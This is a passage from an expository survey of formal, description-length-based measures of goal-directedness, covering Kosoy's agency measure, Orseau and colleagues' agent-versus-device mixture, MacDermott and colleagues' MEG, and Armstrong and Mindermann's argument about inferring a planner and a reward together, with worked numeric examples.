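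The planner's inequality holds for every reward in C, including the shortest, so K(π) − L_min(C) is at most k_p. The same limit applies to the canonical length, which is never below L_min. By the agreement theorem, the summed length is at most k_c bits below L_min, so its limit is k_p + k_c. The class of the made-to-fit reward guarantees a score of at least −k_w, or −(k_w + k_c) with the canonical length. Purposeful and aimless policies therefore score within a constant of zero, whichever length the observer uses.

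The planner's rule for ties affects the score. In an open 32-by-32 grid, 961 cells offer two equally good moves towards cell 700. If a policy's choices in those cells look like coin tosses, its description is about 961 bits longer than the goal's. This apparently huge score comes from choices that the goal does not explain. If an observer adds 961 bits to the goal's description to record those choices, the difference in length is again only a constant.

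Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, encountered this collapse while looking for a purely behavioural definition of goal-directedness. Kosoy first concluded that any such definition must count computing time as well as length, but then noticed that the collapse can also be avoided by putting the agent in a setting where no program can plan perfectly.

### Kosoy's agency measure

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a research overview from 2023, Kosoy applies this idea to agents that do not know their environment. The agent's beliefs are a Solomonoff prior ζ_M, a mixture of all computable environments in which those with shorter programs on a universal machine M get more weight. Its goal is a utility function U, a computable rule that gives every infinite history of observations and actions a number between 0 and 1. The measure is

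g(π) = sup over U and M of [min K(π') − K(U, M)].

The minimum runs over all policies π' that earn at least as much expected utility as π, judged by U and ζ_M. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that prints both U and M, and "sup" means the highest value the bracket reaches or approaches. If the shortest policy that does at least as well as π takes 500 bits, and U and M together take 60, then g(π) is at least 440.

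For a computable policy π, g is at most K(π), up to a constant, because π is itself one of the policies that do at least as well as π. Kosoy therefore interprets g as the number of bits in π's description that contribute to its agency. At every level of complexity, there are policies for which nearly all the bits contribute. For AIXI, the ideal agent that maximises expected utility under a Solomonoff prior, g is infinite. Changing the reference machine for K changes g by at most a constant.

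The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so no planner can turn U into the optimal policy, and this prevents the collapse. If the prior is replaced with a known finite environment, a planner can do this. Some optimal policy for U then takes at most K(U) + k_p bits and does at least as well as π, so g is at most k_p for every policy, and a perfect maze-solver would get nearly the same score as a twitching robot.

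A reader raised the wrapper as an objection to Kosoy, inferring from its contrived reward that a policy can never be much more complex than the reward it maximises. Kosoy replied that this is true of the contrived reward, which is why it scores about zero, but may not be true of other utilities. A policy has a high g only if some other utility is much shorter than every policy that does equally well. The reader had called the wrapper's overhead minimal, but by Kosoy's standard it is very large, because a high g requires a substantially negative overhead.

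### What happens to equivalent goals

In this setting, U is a function of the whole history, so rewards that differ by potential shaping, such as the goal reward and the step cost, give the same utility up to a constant, provided that the agent can observe the end of the episode. Writing the goal as a utility over histories therefore works almost like a canonicaliser for shaping. The length of that canonical form is still the length of its shortest program, which can add up step costs without including the cell number.

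Other equivalent utilities remain. The first term of g depends on U only through the set of policies that do at least as well as π. If two utilities give the same set, g subtracts the length of the shorter one, so g uses the shortest-member measure.

Kosoy hoped that a perfect agent would at least determine its own utility, and conjectured that if AIXI has the same policy for two computable utilities, they agree near every history up to scaling and an added constant. This turned out to be false as stated. Take an action that the policy never chooses as its first, and set the utility of every history that begins with it to 0. The policy is still optimal, but the utility has changed. (Weaker versions of the conjecture might still be true.)

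Kosoy also proposed two variants that count encodings. Let P(U, M) be the probability that a random policy earns at least as much as π, where a machine fed with coin tosses supplies the random policy. Then

g'(π) = sup over U and M of [log₂(1/P(U, M)) − K(U, M)],

g''(π) = log₂ of the average of 1/P(U, M),

where the average in g'' is over utilities and machines that coin tosses also generate. So g' sums over policies but still subtracts the length of a single utility, while g'' sums over both.

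Kosoy notes that, up to constants, g' is at most g and at most g''. Both inequalities hold because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. The shortest policy that does as well as π, of length K, contributes 2^(−K) to P, so log₂(1/P) is at most K and g' is at most g. In g'', any single pair (U, M) contributes at least 2^(−K(U, M)) × 1/P(U, M) to the average, so g'' is at least g'. Since π itself contributes 2^(−K(π)) to P, none of the three measures can exceed K(π) by more than a constant.

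Summing over policies lowers the score and summing over utilities raises it, so g'' could be higher or lower than g. Suppose π does well under 256 different 12-bit utilities, the shortest policies that match it are 30 bits long, and everything else is negligible.

| Policies of 30 bits that match π under each utility | g | g' | g'' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 26 |
| 1,024 | 18 | 8 | 16 |

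These lengths are invented, and the three numbers might always be close in a universal language. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists as an open problem whether g' and g'' equal g up to a constant. Kosoy slightly prefers g because it is the only one of the three for which nearly all of a complex policy's bits are known to be able to count toward goal-directedness.

The agreement theorem does not settle the question, because its proof needs a program that sorts objects into classes, and no program can determine exactly which policies do as well as π under an uncomputable prior. The utilities that g'' adds up also don't have to be equivalent. If the 256 utilities in the example are 256 different goals that π happens to serve, there need not be a shorter name for any one of them, but g'' still gives π credit for all of them. The ratio Xu and Rivera used has the same property.

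### Optimisers that are short programs

Another reader pointed out that a very capable agent may have a low g. One can approximate AIXI with a program that contains a search procedure of c bits, the utility U and a number n that says how long to search. The number n can be enormous and still take few bits to write. The Ackermann function A grows so fast that A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits, so setting n to A(k, k) allows an absurdly long search, while naming k takes only about log₂k bits. The whole agent then has a length of about

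c + K(U) + log₂k.

Subtracting the length of U leaves c + log₂k. An observer might get a higher score by attributing a different utility V to the agent. If V is at most c bits shorter than U, the score rises by at most c. If V is more than c bits shorter, running the same search procedure on V gives a policy of c + K(V) + log₂k bits. The reader assumed that this policy does at least as well by V as the original agent, which is plausible but unproven. If so, the score is again c + log₂k. With c = 1,000 and k = 1,000,000, g is at most about 2,020 bits, even if U is far more complex and the agent pursues it almost perfectly.

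Kosoy accepted the point and expects g to be only a toy model. A realistic version would replace K with a measure that also counts computation. Kosoy had earlier sketched such a measure, which represents a policy as a circuit printed by a program and combines five quantities: the length of the program, the time and memory needed to print the circuit, and the time and memory needed to run it. The measure uses the logarithms of the times, so searching through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much as writing down n bits.

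This penalty on computing time separates hard planning from easy planning. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds one bit. If the best way to plan is to try 2⁵⁰⁰ possibilities, the policy takes about 500 bits, whether a program searches for it or contains it. A 10-bit goal then leaves a gap of about 490 bits. But in the 1,024-cell maze, a search outward from the goal takes perhaps 10,000 steps, which adds only 13 bits. The maze-solver still gets a low score unless the penalty is much larger.

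*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses a fixed work budget instead of a penalty on work. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest extra input that lets an agent reach a required performance within that budget. In the maze, an agent with a large budget needs only the goal cell's number, while one with no time to search needs directions.

Once computation time counts, equivalent rewards are no longer interchangeable. Suppose someone shapes the maze's goal reward, using the best obtainable return from each cell as the potential. An agent can then act optimally by comparing immediate rewards, without searching. But a table of the potential takes thousands of bits, and a program that computes it has to do the search itself. The shortest reward in the class may therefore not give the best complete explanation. An observer has to minimise the reward's length plus the time needed to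 plan with it, and the answer depends on how much weight time gets relative to length.

### A mixture over goals

Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation with Bayes' rule. A "device" maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" pursues a utility u. They start with even odds and calculate how probable the observed actions are under a mixture of all devices, M_d, and under a mixture of all agents,

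M_g = the sum over u of w_u × π_u(actions),

where w_u is the prior weight of u. The probability that the system is an agent is M_g/(M_g + M_d). Their agents take a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε.

These predictions depend on u only through the set of best actions at each step, so utilities that always have the same best actions give the same predictions, and their weights add up. If each program for a utility gets a weight of 2^(−length), as in the version with Solomonoff's prior, the total weight of a class C of such utilities is 2^(−L_sum(C)). This measure therefore uses exactly the summed length, with utilities counted as equivalent when they have the same optimal policies.

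The experiment has four utilities with equal weights, one for reaching each of four coloured balloons in a grid. The devices choose an action from the last action and the type of cell ahead. If the system walks ten steps straight up to the red balloon, and no other balloon explains the walk, each step has one best action, so π_u is 1/11 and M_g is 1/44. M_d is 1/880, because a device has to learn to keep going up, and the probability of an agent is 0.95. If the balloon is instead five cells up and five to the right, and the system approaches it in a regular zigzag, nine of the ten steps have two best actions, which divides M_g by 512. A device needs only the rule "turn after every step", and M_d is 1/3,136. The probability of an agent falls to 0.12, because M_g takes no account of the regular way in which the system broke the ties.

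With equal weights, the result depends on how many versions of each goal are on the list. Adding a shaped copy of the red goal would raise its share from 1/4 to 2/5, and the probability of an agent given the straight walk from 0.95 to 0.97, even though the copy adds no new predictions. Keeping one utility per class or using weights that fall with length can prevent this.

The collapse returns if the devices include all programs. Orseau and colleagues note that a device can then contain an interpreter for agents, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the interpreter's length to the description. If the interpreter has k bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^k to 1, however long the observer watches. This limit hardly matters in practice when k is large, but k depends on the language and not on the system.

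As a remedy, they suggest a speed prior for devices, which takes computing time into account. Their calculation doesn't penalize agents for the computing time that planning takes, however, so almost everything might now look like an agent. To compensate, they propose lowering a utility's weight from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ), where ℓ is its length. This also changes how equivalent encodings count. With the usual weights, 256 encodings of 18 bits have the same total weight as a single encoding of 10 bits. With the new weights, the 256 encodings have a total weight of 2^(8−36) = 2^(−28), while the single one has a weight of 2^(−20). Goals whose descriptions contain arbitrary choices are therefore at a disadvantage, which summing was supposed to remove.

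### Evidence without a charge for length

Matt MacDermott and colleagues leave out goal length in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a utility function predicts the system's actions than random guessing does. The model of an agent makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β is the agent's competence. MEG uses whichever β predicts best. In their example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best model has an average log-probability of −0.50, and random guessing between two directions has −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69.

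MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility by any non-zero number or adding a constant leaves MEG unchanged. If the utility doubles, the best β halves, and the predictions stay the same. They do not discuss potential shaping, but it also leaves MEG unchanged if the potential is zero in all final states, because it lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

Utilities that share only their optimal actions can get different MEG scores. Suppose an agent has three actions and takes each of the first two half the time. A utility of 1, 0 and 0 predicts this behavior poorly and gives a MEG of 0.06. A utility of 1, 0.9 and 0 has the same optimal action but gives 0.37, because the second action is worth almost as much as the first and so is predicted to be chosen often.

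When the utility is unknown, MEG is the maximum over a set of candidates. Adding an equivalent utility to the set doesn't change the maximum, so none of the three lengths affects it. The maximum also favours demanding goals. In the gridworld experiment with the widening goal, MEG for an unknown utility stayed high even as MEG for the true reward fell. The agent always went to the nearest squares, and a narrower utility that rewarded only those squares explained this behaviour better.

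MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complex utilities as an alternative to restricting what a utility may depend on. With such a penalty, the choice of length can decide the outcome. Suppose an agent makes 100 moves through the maze to cell 700, where the episode ends, and each move is the only optimal one of four. MEG is then 2 bits per move, or 200 bits in total. The penalty subtracts the number of bits that the goal's description needs to specify its target, in a language that cannot run a planner.

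| Reward whose length counts | Bits | MEG minus length |
|---|---|---|
| step cost (shortest member) | 0 | 200 |
| designer's goal reward | 10 | 190 |
| table of optimal actions (canonical form) | 2,046 | −1,846 |

The summed length would give about the same result as the shortest member, so the 100 moves are strong evidence of a goal by both measures. They are strong evidence against a goal by the canonical reward, because it describes the best move in every cell of the maze, including the many that the agent never visited.

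The collapse does not occur here, because the comparison is with random guessing, which cannot contain a planner. But random guessing is also easy to beat. A robot that moves up 100 times in a row gives 200 bits of evidence for the very short goal "1 for moving up". A length penalty rules out a reward made to fit an arbitrary policy, but not a simple reward for a simple habit. Excluding the seemingly aimless robot requires either rival explanations, like the devices of Orseau and colleagues, or a utility that cannot depend on actions.

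### Separating the planner from the reward

All these measures assume a fixed planner, meaning the way a system gets from its goal to its actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann consider the case where the observer must infer the planner as well as the goal. Ambiguity about an optimal agent's reward is less serious, because further experiments can reduce it. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), identifying a goal this way requires an observer who sees everything and can design new environments for the agent, and an agent that is optimal and generalises perfectly. Humans are not optimal, and watching them in more environments does not reveal which of their actions are mistakes.

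Besides the pair (−p, −R), which reverses both planner and reward, Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate explanations of any policy π:

- The planner ignores its reward and always produces π, and the reward is zero.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does.

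Each degenerate pair is about as short as any explanation of π can be. We can build it from the shortest pair (p, R) that produces π by running p on R and constructing the degenerate pair from the resulting π. A reasonable language can express these steps in a few bits.

The second half of their argument is a conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to contain such facts and the judgement that they are biases rather than preferences.

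None of the three lengths removes the problem. Adding a short instruction to reverse both p and R turns any program for (p, R) into a program for (−p, −R), so the shortest and summed lengths of the two pairs differ by at most a constant. A linear canonicaliser, such as value-adjusted levelling, maps −R to R's canonical form with the signs flipped.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and this explanation has degenerate rivals too, such as an empty universe with a law that lists everything that will happen. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Kokotajlo also found a gap in the conjecture. A reasonable pair may be very complex, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program for that behaviour might work by applying the reasonable planner to the reasonable reward. The degenerate pairs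 would then have to contain the reasonable pair in order to produce π, and would be slightly longer. (Kokotajlo did not believe this hypothesis, but thought that the paper had not refuted it.)

Armstrong answered that a reasonable pair determines both the policy and a bias function, which measures how far the person falls short of their own goals in each situation. Let A be the shortest program for the policy, and B the shortest program for the policy and the bias function together. If n programs of at most B's length produce the policy, anyone who knows the policy can identify B with log₂n more bits. So if B is only slightly longer than A, there must be a simple way to get from the policy to the biases. Nobody has found one, which Armstrong took as evidence that B is much longer.

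The coding theorem shows why n is small when B is nearly as short as A. All programs for the policy together weigh at most 2^(−|A|), up to a constant factor, and each of the n programs weighs at least 2^(−|B|). Hence

log₂n ≤ |B| − |A| + a constant.

If A has 10,000 bits and B has 10,020, about 20 bits plus a constant are enough to identify B. But the method that uses those bits must run every program of up to 10,020 bits and wait for the right ones to halt. Nobody could carry this out, so the fact that philosophers and economists have not found a usable method is weak evidence that no short one exists. Armstrong's inference would be stronger for a measure of complexity that includes computing time. But the paper's appendix shows that the first degenerate pair stays simple even under such a measure, because a planner that ignores its reward takes no longer to run than the policy.

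Kokotajlo's hypothesis also fails to rule out the reversed pair. Kokotajlo thought that if simplicity could not rule out this pair, it could not rule out a physical theory with a pointless double negation either. That may be so, but the two versions of the theory predict the same events, so it does not matter which one a physicist uses. By contrast, someone who tries to help a person by maximising that person's reward function would do the opposite if they used −R instead of R.

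Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about rationality that behaviour alone cannot supply. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. But two observers who agree on a planner, a language and a definition of equivalent goals can still define the same score, even if they can only estimate it. For MEG, they must also agree on the sign of β. MEG allows β to be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same 0.69 as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than chance.
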